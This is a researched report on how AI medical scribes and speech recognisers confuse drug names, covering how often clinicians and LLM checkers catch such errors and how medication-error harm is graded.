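Identifying isolated words through the babble of 20 voices is unlike most pharmacists' work, so such experiments may not predict real mistakes. In a 2016 study summarised by Lambert and colleagues, Schroeder and colleagues tested whether they do. Eighty people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and members of the public, tried to see, hear or remember drug names under difficult conditions. The researchers compared the error rate for each pair of names, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, with the rate at which a large pharmacy chain had confused the same pair.

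Their best model explained 37% of the variation in the chain's error rates. It then explained 45% of the variation at a second chain, which is good evidence that the first result wasn't due to chance. Some of the remaining variation may come from factors that a laboratory test of names leaves out, such as packaging, a drug's position on the shelf or how carefully each shop reports its mistakes.

A company naming a new drug doesn't know which existing drug people will confuse it with. Hydroxyzine, for example, gets mixed up with hydralazine, Hydrocet, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide. Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, therefore tested 77 single names on 19 pharmacists and 18 technicians. A name's error rate in the laboratory correlated at 0.50 with its total error rate at a pharmacy chain, so one explains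 about a quarter of the variation in the other. This is useful for choosing between candidate names, but too weak to predict how often people will confuse a particular drug.

### Screening new names

Regulators mostly rely on software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a free program called POCA, which compares a drug name with several databases of existing ones, according to the FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program*. The program gives each pair a score from 0 to 100 for spelling and another for sound, then averages the two. The FDA treats an average of 70 or more as high similarity, 55 to 69 as moderate and anything lower as low.

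Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, ran the program on 95 pairs of generic names from the FDA's and ISMP's lists of confused drugs. The average score was 69.5, just under the threshold for high similarity, and 52% of the pairs fell below it. These are some of the scores:

| Pair | POCA score |
|---|---|
| Cycloserine and cyclosporine | 88 |
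| Prednisolone and prednisone | 85 |
| Hydrochlorothiazide and hydroxyzine | 58 |
| Hydromorphone and morphine | 56 |
| Olanzapine and quetiapine | 54 |
| Alprazolam and clonazepam | 50 |
| Metformin and metronidazole | 46 |

Morphine and hydromorphone score 76 for spelling but only 36 for sound, a difference their average doesn't show. A speech recogniser may therefore be less likely to confuse them than a tired reader is. Olanzapine and quetiapine are both antipsychotics, and alprazolam and clonazepam are both sedatives of the same class. People may confuse the names in each pair because the drugs have similar uses, which a comparison of names can't detect.

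Karet's results also show false alarms. On average, each name on the lists had 11 other marketed names that scored 70 or more against it. For 72% of the names, at least one other drug name scored higher than the one people had reportedly confused it with. The program can therefore find many similar names, but its scores often don't show which of them people will confuse with the original.

The American programme that approves generic names, where Karet works, began using POCA in 2018. Every name on the lists predates 2018. Screening may keep new confusing names off the market, but doctors will still prescribe the old ones, and scribes will have to transcribe them.

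### Tall-man lettering

For existing names, the usual remedy is to capitalise the letters that differ, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. This is called tall-man lettering. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* brings together laboratory experiments on it, with error rates that include these:

| People | Test | Errors with tall-man letters | Errors with lowercase |
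|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Mock drug packs | 3% | 7.8% |
| 28 | Similar names in black type | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| 56 | Pairs of different names | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| 56 | Pairs of identical names | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| 127 | Target name absent | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 127 | Target name present | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 144 | Similar names | 16% to 18% | 22% |

Tall-man letters usually reduced errors, though sometimes by very little. When people compared pairs of names, the capitals led to fewer mistakes if the names differed but slightly more if they were identical, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to answer "different". *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* reports that, in the experiment with 144 people, names entirely in capitals had the same error rate as the best tall-man version (16%), so larger letters may explain some of the benefit.

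Evidence from real pharmacies and hospitals is weaker still. Galanter and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had published evidence that tall-man lettering has an effect outside the laboratory. Karet cites a later review that found it marginally effective and suggested that it works mainly on people who know its purpose.

Scott wonders whether software could add tall-man letters to an AI scribe's transcript, to draw the "lazy human eye" to possible errors. That would be easy to do, but checking a draft note is harder than the tasks in most of the experiments, because the note shows "hydrALAzine" without "hydrOXYzine" beside it, and the doctor has to remember which one they said.

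### Swaps that similarity doesn't predict

Name similarity would have predicted some but not all of the wrong drugs that AI systems have written. Lambert and colleagues (1999) found that a normalised edit distance of about 0.66 best separated confused pairs of drug names from random pairs. The table applies this threshold to swaps found by Appen, O'Kane and colleagues, and Fox and colleagues.

| Drug spoken | Drug written | Edits | Distance | Under the limit? |
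|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toradol | Tramadol | 3 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Cetraben | Cetirizine | 5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Esomeprazole | Xarelto | 10 | 0.83 | No |
| Ibuprofen | Nifedipine | 9 | 0.90 | No |

Ibuprofen and nifedipine share one letter pair, "fe". Their distance of 0.90 is greater than the average for random pairs in Lambert's study. The two drugs also belong to different classes.

Either the recogniser or the language model could have made such a swap. In the listening experiments, people named drugs that sounded less like the original as noise increased, and a recogniser might do the same with a very poor recording. But these experiments explain little about a language model's errors, because the model works from text and can write a drug name that sounds nothing like the one in the transcript.

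When speech recognisers get a medical term wrong, they usually seem to produce something with a similar spelling. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* reports that between 68% and 79% of recognisers' substitutions in medical terms differed from the correct term by fewer than five characters, depending on the set of recordings. Many of these are probably misspellings, not real drugs. The other 21% to 32% involved larger changes, and a check that looks only for similarly spelled terms could miss them.

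Human errors show how much such a check might miss. Lambert and colleagues wrote a program that searched a year of orders at the Chicago hospital system for drugs that matched none of the patient's diagnoses but had names similar to a drug that did. It produced 2,405 alerts, which they sorted into ten levels of similarity. Clinicians read the charts for 506 of the alerts and confirmed 60 errors.

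| Similarity level | Charts read | Errors confirmed | Alerts left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 (more similar) | 96 | 44 (46%) | 0 |
| 1 to 5 (less similar) | 410 | 16 (4%) | 1,863 |

Alerts about very similar names were far more likely to be right, but less similar pairs produced so many more alerts that they may account for most of the drug-name errors. If the unread alerts at each level of similarity contained errors at the same rate as those clinicians read, they would contain about 80 more. The totals would then be roughly 96 errors between less similar names and 44 between more similar ones. In one error, a doctor ordered hydrochlorothiazide but probably meant hydroxyzine.

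The estimate is rough because it depends on only 16 confirmed errors. It may also be too low, since the program ignored any pair of names below a minimum similarity. A doctor who ordered nifedipine instead of ibuprofen might not have triggered an alert.

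## Experiments on whether people and machines notice the error

A wrong drug name in a draft note can harm a patient only if it gets past the clinician and any software that checks the draft. Researchers measure how often errors get through by planting them in documents and counting how many the readers correct. In the study whose documents most resembled an AI scribe's draft, doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. Language models that check notes are good at finding wrong statements but poor at finding omissions.

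### Why some errors are hard to see

A reader who doesn't have the recording can detect an error only if it clashes with something, such as normal spelling, the rest of the note or the reader's own memory. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the cardiologists caught a draft containing the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which was well outside their field but would have looked routine in an oncologist's note.

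Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, give examples with fewer clues. A recogniser turned "Rapamune 4 mg", a drug that prevents transplant rejection, into "Verapamil 4 mg", a heart drug. Both names are real, although a pharmacist might query such a low dose of verapamil. In another note, a doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN for pain", meaning only when needed. The recogniser dropped "PRN", which changed the instruction to taking the opioid around the clock. That is also a normal instruction, and the error remained after both a professional transcriptionist and the doctor had reviewed the note.

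### Errors planted in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues, who audited two scribes in 2025, ran a separate experiment that year on AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled drug name
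- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

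Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

The experiment differs from reviewing a scribe's draft in ways that could have made errors easier or harder to notice. Unlike a scribe's user, the doctors had no memory of a consultation to check the drafts against. But they could see the patient's message, whereas a doctor reviewing a note may not have the transcript open. Most of the planted errors were also failures of medical judgement. The drug error was a typo, which should be easier to see than a swap between two real drugs, though some doctors may have noticed it and thought it too minor to fix.

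Readers did better in other experiments. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several published detection rates. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports.

| Readers | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary-care doctors | Edit AI-drafted messages | About 33% |
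| Clinicians with the source document | Find omissions | 50.4% |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words in reports | 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |
| Attending radiologists and residents | Find planted errors in reports | 80.0% |
| Senior radiologists | Find planted errors in reports | 89.3% |

The errors in the last two rows included spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right, which a reader can often detect from the report alone. The radiologists also had only to find errors, whereas the doctors with the AI drafts were trying to answer patients.

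Readers can also find an error and disagree about its importance. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They marked an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but when the radiologists marked a fabrication, they rated it insignificant 71% of the time.

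### Rare errors and trusted drafts

Errors are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts. At the wrong-drug rate of 0.13% per prescription, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day with one prescription each would receive a note with the wrong drug about once every 38 working days. Biro and colleagues suggest that even with errors in 22% of drafts, their doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

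Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search. People looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, for example, miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. This supports the idea that rare drug errors are easier to miss, but the effect may differ in size. A weapon looks different from the objects around it, but "hydralazine" looks wrong only to someone who remembers saying "hydroxyzine". Security screeners also search for a known type of target, while a doctor reading a draft is checking its content and style as well.

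Trust can mislead readers even when they have the source in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

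| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The effect may be weaker for a drug name, because a doctor usually knows which drug they chose a few minutes earlier, whereas rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement that a confident suggestion can easily change. The effect may be stronger for details the patient gave, such as a dose or an allergy, especially if the doctor reviews the note at the end of the day.

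### Proofreading dictated notes

Zhou and colleagues listened to recordings of 217 real notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 and compared each recording with three written versions: the recogniser's text, the transcriptionist's correction and the version the doctor signed.

| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
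| Transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review works. Most of that improvement came from transcriptionists, who work from the recording and correct text for a living. They cut significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remaining 41 to 21.

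An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the doctor, so the doctors' share of the improvement is the better guide to what their review can achieve, though still a rough one. The doctors had dictated every sentence themselves, which should have made a changed word easier to spot than in a note worded by a language model. But they knew that a professional had already checked the text, so they may have read it less carefully. The recogniser is also a decade old, and newer ones leave fewer obvious errors to correct.

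### Unedited notes

Some products record how much of each draft the doctor changes. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes, and doctors had left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A doctor may leave a note unedited because the draft needed no changes, so an unedited note doesn't prove that nobody read it. Doctors in the same pilot rated 356 drafts and reported no concerns about 68% of them. Only 14.9% were left unedited, which suggests that doctors also rewrite drafts that contain no errors, perhaps to suit their own style.

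Editing also doesn't prove that the doctor checked the drugs. Correcting one drug name in a 500-word note changes 0.2% of the words, while rewriting a paragraph about the patient's sore knee might change 10%. Editing rates are more useful for tracking one clinic over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a growing share of unedited notes could be an early sign that doctors are paying less attention, though it could also mean that the drafts have improved.

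### Language models as checkers

Software could check every draft without getting tired. Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges that read both the transcript and the note. They built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was complete and the other was identical except for a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one. They then measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with a tie counting as half:

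Paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note scored lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

These figures overstate how well the judges would detect errors in a clinic, which has no complete version of the note for comparison. When the judges had to decide whether a single note was faulty, the design with the best paired score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Another design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

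Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves nothing to check. A judge can look for a wrongly listed drug in the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy, no phrase in it prompts the judge to look for one. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and automatically optimising the prompt did not solve the problem.

Listing the facts first worked better, because it turns one open question into many closed ones. "Is anything missing?" becomes "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The method has four steps:

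1. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts, which leaves about 38 per note, and grades each by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

Flagging a note when any critical fact is missing avoids the dilution that affects word error rate. Fox and colleagues also tried averaging the judge's answers into a single coverage score, which was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. With the cut-off set so that 2.1% of complete notes raised a false alarm, this score caught 7.6% of the omissions. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same answers.

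A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt and lets the model reason. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the four-step version. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on their constructed notes, then on 261 commercial notes from their census. The panel of AI models had verified an omission in 87 of the commercial notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Constructed notes: omissions caught | Constructed notes: false alarms | Commercial notes: omissions caught | Commercial notes: false alarms |
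|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact list in four steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact list in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged many more of the commercial notes, because real notes leave out more facts than the constructed ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the census missed. When Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold for commercial notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms.

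In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. At those rates, if a clinic checked 1,000 notes, 154 would have an omission. The software would flag about 50 of those and miss about 104. It would also flag about 44 notes without an omission.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions in which the fact was gone from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The four-step version caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four. A doctor could still find the fact by reading the whole note, but not by checking only the allergy list.

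A wrong-drug error is usually an alteration, a kind of error that judges detect well. That helps only if the language model made the swap, because a recogniser's error is already in the transcript. The four-step method can also miss an invented drug, which doesn't remove any fact from the note, so a clinic would need a separate check for additions. Fox and colleagues' company runs such judges commercially, though the study's results are not especially favourable to them.

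Checkers that read only the finished text can also find many errors. *RadCLARE*, a model trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports, found 437 of the 506 errors that experts marked in 1,000 reports, and 88.3% of its alerts were correct. But such checkers can't detect an error that leaves the text looking normal, such as the omission of "PRN" from the oxycodone instruction.

### Checks that use outside information

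Finding a speech recogniser's error requires information from outside the transcript and the note, such as the patient's diagnoses. Galanter and colleagues studied alerts that compared a patient's diagnoses with the drug ordered. The prescriber could then add a diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order.

The researchers counted an alert as having intercepted a name confusion if the prescriber abandoned the order and ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes. Two clinicians also had to agree that the patient had no plausible need for the first drug. Over nearly six years, 127,458 alerts intercepted 176 such errors, or one for every 724 alerts. In 100 of these errors, the prescriber had confused the inhaled and nasal forms of fluticasone. Excluding fluticasone alerts, the rate was about one error per 1,600 alerts.

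That would be a heavy burden if the system were only meant to catch wrong drugs, but it also prompted doctors to keep the problem list up to date. Galanter and colleagues therefore argue that catching drug errors added no extra nuisance. The alerts also caught confusions that a list of known pairs would have missed, since 36 of the 39 pairs weren't on the most widely circulated list of confused names.

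The method protects against some swaps much better than others. It works best for drugs with few uses, so the hospital had alerts for hydralazine but not for hydroxyzine. If a scribe wrote "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine", the order would go through without an alert. The reverse error would also go through for a patient prescribed hydroxyzine for an itch if their problem list included high blood pressure. The alerts appear when someone orders a drug, so they don't correct a wrong name in a note that another doctor later reads.

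The recording is a better source because it contains what the doctor said. A scribe could link each line of the note to the matching audio, so the doctor could check a drug name with one click. None of the experiments above tested such links. The closest evidence comes from radiology, where *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a tool that looks for left-right errors. It was 97.4% accurate when it used the report's text and 98.3% accurate when it also used the image. A link helps only if the doctor clicks it, and the doctor has little reason to do so when the drug name looks right.

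A recogniser calculates how probable each word is, so the software could flag any drug name below a chosen probability for the doctor to check. This would miss wrong names that the recogniser rated as highly probable, and any that the language model changed later.

Doctors may also ignore the flags. The transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study marked unclear audio with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A highlighted drug name is easier to overlook than a blank, because a sentence with a drug name in it already looks complete.

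### Does clinician review make these errors safe?

Official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on clinicians to check the output. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), an analysis of such guidance, found that the documents agreed most clearly on the need for verification. Manitoba's medical regulator, for instance, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record, and some rules also require a signed statement that they have done so. *From authoring to editing* (2026) points out that verification works only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens.

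The review is worth keeping because the clinician was in the room and may be the only person who knows which drug they meant. Doctors also seem to concentrate on catching the important errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, doctors removed about half of the significant errors that the transcriptionists had left, but only 29% of all errors. A pharmacist or the patient may catch some of the rest.

But the measured catch rates are far too low to make the errors safe. A million notes would be expected to contain roughly 1,300 wrong drugs. About 650 would remain if doctors caught them as often as they caught errors in the dictated notes, and about 870 if they caught them only as often as in the AI-drafted messages. Reviewers would have to catch 99% to leave only 13.

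Both miss rates come from mixtures of errors. Doctors may miss a wrong but plausible drug name more often than these rates, or less often because they know their own patients. None of these experiments swapped one real drug for another in a scribe's note and gave the note to the doctor who had held the consultation, so the miss rate for such swaps is unknown. Doctors' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites independent evaluations that found more transcription errors than users perceived.

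More careful reading would probably help, but it takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 90 minutes for 20 notes. A clinic that bought a scribe to save time is unlikely to want its doctors to spend longer. It might be quicker to show the doctor each new drug and dose separately for confirmation, much as the fact list gives a language model one thing to check at a time. But doctors might learn to click "confirm" without reading, so the idea would need its own test with planted errors.

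## What incident reports show about harm

Experiments with planted errors show how often doctors miss a mistake, but not how the mistake affects patients. Incident reports, which hospitals and pharmacies have collected for decades, can show those effects. They are good for learning how an error happened but a poor guide to how often such errors happen. Reports about AI tools already describe wrong drugs and lost negations in real patients' records. These accounts contain no confirmed case of a patient harmed because an AI scribe swapped one drug name for another, but such a case would be very hard to trace.

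### What a report can teach

ISMP's *Can we ensure medication safety with the use of speech recognition software* describes a pharmacist who received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug. The patient's record didn't mention cancer, so the pharmacist called the prescriber, who had wanted prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea. The prescriber had spoken the name to speech recognition software and picked the wrong drug from the list it offered. The prescriber cancelled the order and entered the right drug.

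That single report is enough to suggest a remedy, such as showing each drug's purpose in the list, but not to estimate how often prescribers make this mistake. ISMP's *Why “Benchmarking” Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* argues that hospitals should never compare their error rates, because they define errors differently and report them unevenly. Staff are more likely to report an error if it was severe or reached the patient. Some skip reporting because it takes too long or because earlier reports changed nothing. A hospital can therefore lower its reported error rate by discouraging reports.

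The National Academies, which advise the US government, cite many studies in which voluntary reporting greatly underestimated medication errors. They attribute this partly to time pressure and fear of punishment.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, analysed 1,044 error reports from outpatient pharmacies. Wrong drugs were the most common type, with 205 reports (19.6%), followed by incorrect medication lists, with 178 (17.0%). More than half of the errors reached the patient. Calculating an error rate would require the number of prescriptions the pharmacies filled, and the reports leave out errors that nobody noticed.

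### Where the 0.13% comes from

Direct observation provides both missing numbers. Between June 2000 and April 2001, Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) sent observers to 50 American pharmacies in six cities to compare the contents and label of each new prescription with the doctor's written order. A pharmacist confirmed any error and corrected it before the patient received the drug.

The early results covered 5,784 prescriptions. Pharmacy staff caught 74 mistakes, and the observers found 91 more. The staff would not have reported those 91 because they didn't know about them.

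Lambert's *Preventing Drug Product Confusion Errors* cites the final results for the figure that 0.13% of prescriptions were filled with the wrong drug. The Pennsylvania agency reports a final count of 77 errors of all types in 4,481 prescriptions. The widely quoted 0.13% is therefore based on about six wrong drugs. With a count that small, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.29%, so a million prescriptions might include between about 490 and 2,900 wrong drugs, with a best estimate of 1,300.

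Six out of 77 is about 8%, whereas wrong-drug errors made up 19.6% of the Pennsylvania reports. The difference fits ISMP's view that staff report serious errors more readily, though the two sources also classify errors differently.

Lambert multiplied the rate by 3 billion prescriptions a year to estimate 3.9 million wrong-drug errors a year in the United States. In a later report on hearing drug names, Lambert and colleagues used 4 billion prescriptions and got 5.2 million. Neither total is an independent count, because both were calculated from the same rate.

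The true rate may have been higher, because pharmacies that expected to do badly could decline, and staff may have been more careful with an observer present. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, the hospital study by Galanter and colleagues, cites other research that puts wrong-drug errors at one or more per thousand prescriptions, which is at least the same order of magnitude.

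The 0.13% figure describes how accurately pharmacies filled prescriptions 25 years ago. If a doctor had ordered the wrong drug and the pharmacy had supplied it as ordered, the observers would have counted the prescription as correct. An AI scribe's error would normally occur before the pharmacy filled the prescription, so the figure gives a sense of scale but does not estimate how often scribes get a drug wrong.

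### Grading harm from A to I

Reporting programmes also need a common way to describe what happened to the patient. The usual American scale is the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022). It has nine categories, which the council groups into no error (A), error without harm (B to D), error with harm (E to H) and death (I).

In the table, the category A example comes from the Chicago hospital system where doctors confused cycloserine with cyclosporine, and the category B example is the procarbazine order. The category F example is from ISMP (2025). The others are invented and follow a patient who needs hydroxyzine for an itch but gets hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

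| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | An ordering screen shows two similar names together |
| B | An error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist questions the order for procarbazine |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm | The patient takes one tablet and feels no different |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A nurse checks the patient's blood pressure for several hours |
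| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed intervention | The patient becomes faint and needs fluids |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that caused or prolonged a hospital stay | A patient returns to hospital after getting budesonide, a steroid, instead of bumetanide, a diuretic |
| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm | The patient faints, falls and has a lasting brain injury |
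| H | The patient needed intervention to stay alive | The patient's blood pressure collapses and doctors have to support the circulation |
| I | The error may have contributed to death | The patient dies after the collapse |

The words "may have contributed" mean a reporter doesn't have to prove the error caused the harm. Failing to give a drug counts as an error that reaches the patient.

As NCC MERP explains, the index classifies errors by outcome, and outcomes depend partly on luck. The procarbazine order belongs in category B only because a pharmacist made a phone call. An order for the wrong vitamin would also be in category B if a pharmacist caught it. A false aspirin allergy in a patient's record stays there too until someone acts on it, however dangerous the error is.

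Reviewers therefore have to judge potential harm separately, by asking what would probably have happened if nobody had intervened. In a poster on medication incidents, Stephens found 12 that had caused little or no harm but could have caused severe harm. Six involved drugs that act on the nervous system, such as opioids. A review based only on outcomes could have missed all 12. But potential harm is a matter of opinion. When three reviewers sorted incidents into minor and severe, their agreement (kappa) was 0.519, about the same as for the two doctors who rated transcription errors for Ellis and colleagues.

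### Lists of dangerous drugs and confusing names

Reports also inform two kinds of list that hospitals use to decide which drugs need extra safeguards. One covers high-alert medications, which ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines as drugs with a heightened risk of causing significant harm when used in error. Errors with these drugs may be no more common than with others, so the list reflects how severe the harm can be. ISMP started the list in 1989 with six drugs (ISMP, 2024) and now also uses surveys and expert review to update it.

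The other list covers confused names and is a rough guide to which confusions are likely. ISMP (2024) lists pairs that have appeared in one of the organisation's newsletters or in the official lists of names with tall-man letters. It doesn't distinguish pairs that people confuse every week from pairs that someone confused once. The list includes hydroxyzine and hydralazine, and penicillin and penicillamine. It doesn't include two swaps that Fox and colleagues found in scribes' notes (ibuprofen for nifedipine and Cetraben for cetirizine), so a program that checked notes only for listed pairs would have missed both.

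The lists are more useful together. The list of confused names pairs hydroxyzine with five others, including hydromorphone, an opioid, and hydroxyurea, a cancer drug. Lambert gives opioids and cancer drugs as examples of high-alert medications, and suggests that pharmacies look first for pairs of similarly named drugs that come in the same strength and include at least one high-alert drug. One such pair is Cardene, a blood-pressure drug, and codeine, an opioid, which both come in 30 mg doses.

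Lambert also points out that harm depends on the direction of the swap. A patient who gets procarbazine instead of prochlorperazine takes chemotherapy for nausea. In the opposite swap, a patient with cancer goes without treatment. The list of confused names shows pairs in both directions but has no harm rating for either direction.

### Do different effects make a swap worse?

Confusing two drugs with similar effects ought to be safer than confusing two with different effects, because the patient still gets some treatment for the right condition. Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues (2015), in *Relationship between incident types and impact on patients in drug name errors*, looked at whether this was true at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan. Over seven years, the hospital's pharmacists filled 664,887 routine inpatient prescriptions and picked the wrong drug 704 times. Pharmacy inspectors caught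 all but 73 of these errors.

The study divided 600 of the errors into those involving drugs with similar effects and those involving drugs with different effects but similar names or appearances.

| Stage | Similar effects | Different effects, similar name or appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug picked | 488 | 112 |
| Missed by inspectors | 45 (9.2%) | 21 (18.8%) |
| Taken by a patient | 4 | 3 |
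| Patient harmed | 1 | 3 |

A difference in effect between two drugs doesn't seem to make a swap harder for inspectors to catch. Inspectors missed twice as large a share of the swaps between drugs with different effects, but that comparison leaves out 104 errors in which the drugs had different effects and nothing obvious in common. Inspectors missed only seven of those (6.7%). Including them lowers the miss rate for drugs with different effects to 13.0%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The miss rate was highest for drugs that only looked alike (six of 22 errors), followed by drugs that only had similar names (11 of 74).

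The evidence on harm is suggestive but very limited. All three patients who took a drug with a different effect were harmed, compared with one of the four who took a drug with a similar effect. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. The result is stronger when harm is measured as a share of all the original mistakes: 2.7% for drugs with a different effect and 0.2% for drugs with a similar effect. Chance would rarely produce that gap, but it depends on only four harmed patients, and moving one from the first group to the second would make chance a plausible explanation.

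Tsuji and colleagues conclude that swaps based on name or appearance are likely to cause severe harm. Their results don't support this, because all four patients had moderate harm that needed no treatment. The study also excluded injections and narcotics, which can be especially dangerous. Morphine and hydromorphone, for example, are both opioids, but hydromorphone is several times as strong, so a swap between them can be serious even though the drugs are similar.

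A second study from the same hospital gives clearer evidence that the most common errors aren't the most harmful. Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses*, compared three types of error in 758,310 prescriptions for oral drugs over eight years:

| Stage | Wrong number of tablets | Wrong drug | Wrong strength |
|---|---|---|---|
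| Pharmacist's error | 2,588 | 650 | 392 |
| Missed by inspectors | 117 | 73 | 38 |
| Taken by a patient | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Patient harmed | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Wrong drugs made up 17.9% of the errors but accounted for five of the seven harmed patients. Miscounted tablets made up 71.3% and harmed nobody. Halving the miscounts would have cut total errors by more than a third without preventing any of this harm.

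Most of the patients and years in the two studies overlap, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Both also depend on staff reports, so they leave out cases where a patient took the wrong drug and nobody noticed.

### Errors from AI tools in real records

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives two examples that closely match the errors found in experiments. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the record showed demyelination (damage to the covering of nerves, as in multiple sclerosis) when the test had found none. Another recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed.

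Patients are often the ones who notice these errors, according to the watchdog. Audits of AI scribes mostly examine drafts, but an error that a patient finds in their record or a hospital letter has usually already got past the clinician's review. The English health service uses 27 different scribes, so a fault in one wouldn't necessarily show up in the others.

Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes another error that a patient found. She had agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her appointment, and a medical letter then falsely stated that she had used psychedelic mushrooms. Patients are well placed to spot a false statement about their own lives, but they may be less likely to recognise a wrong drug name, especially if the prescription is new.

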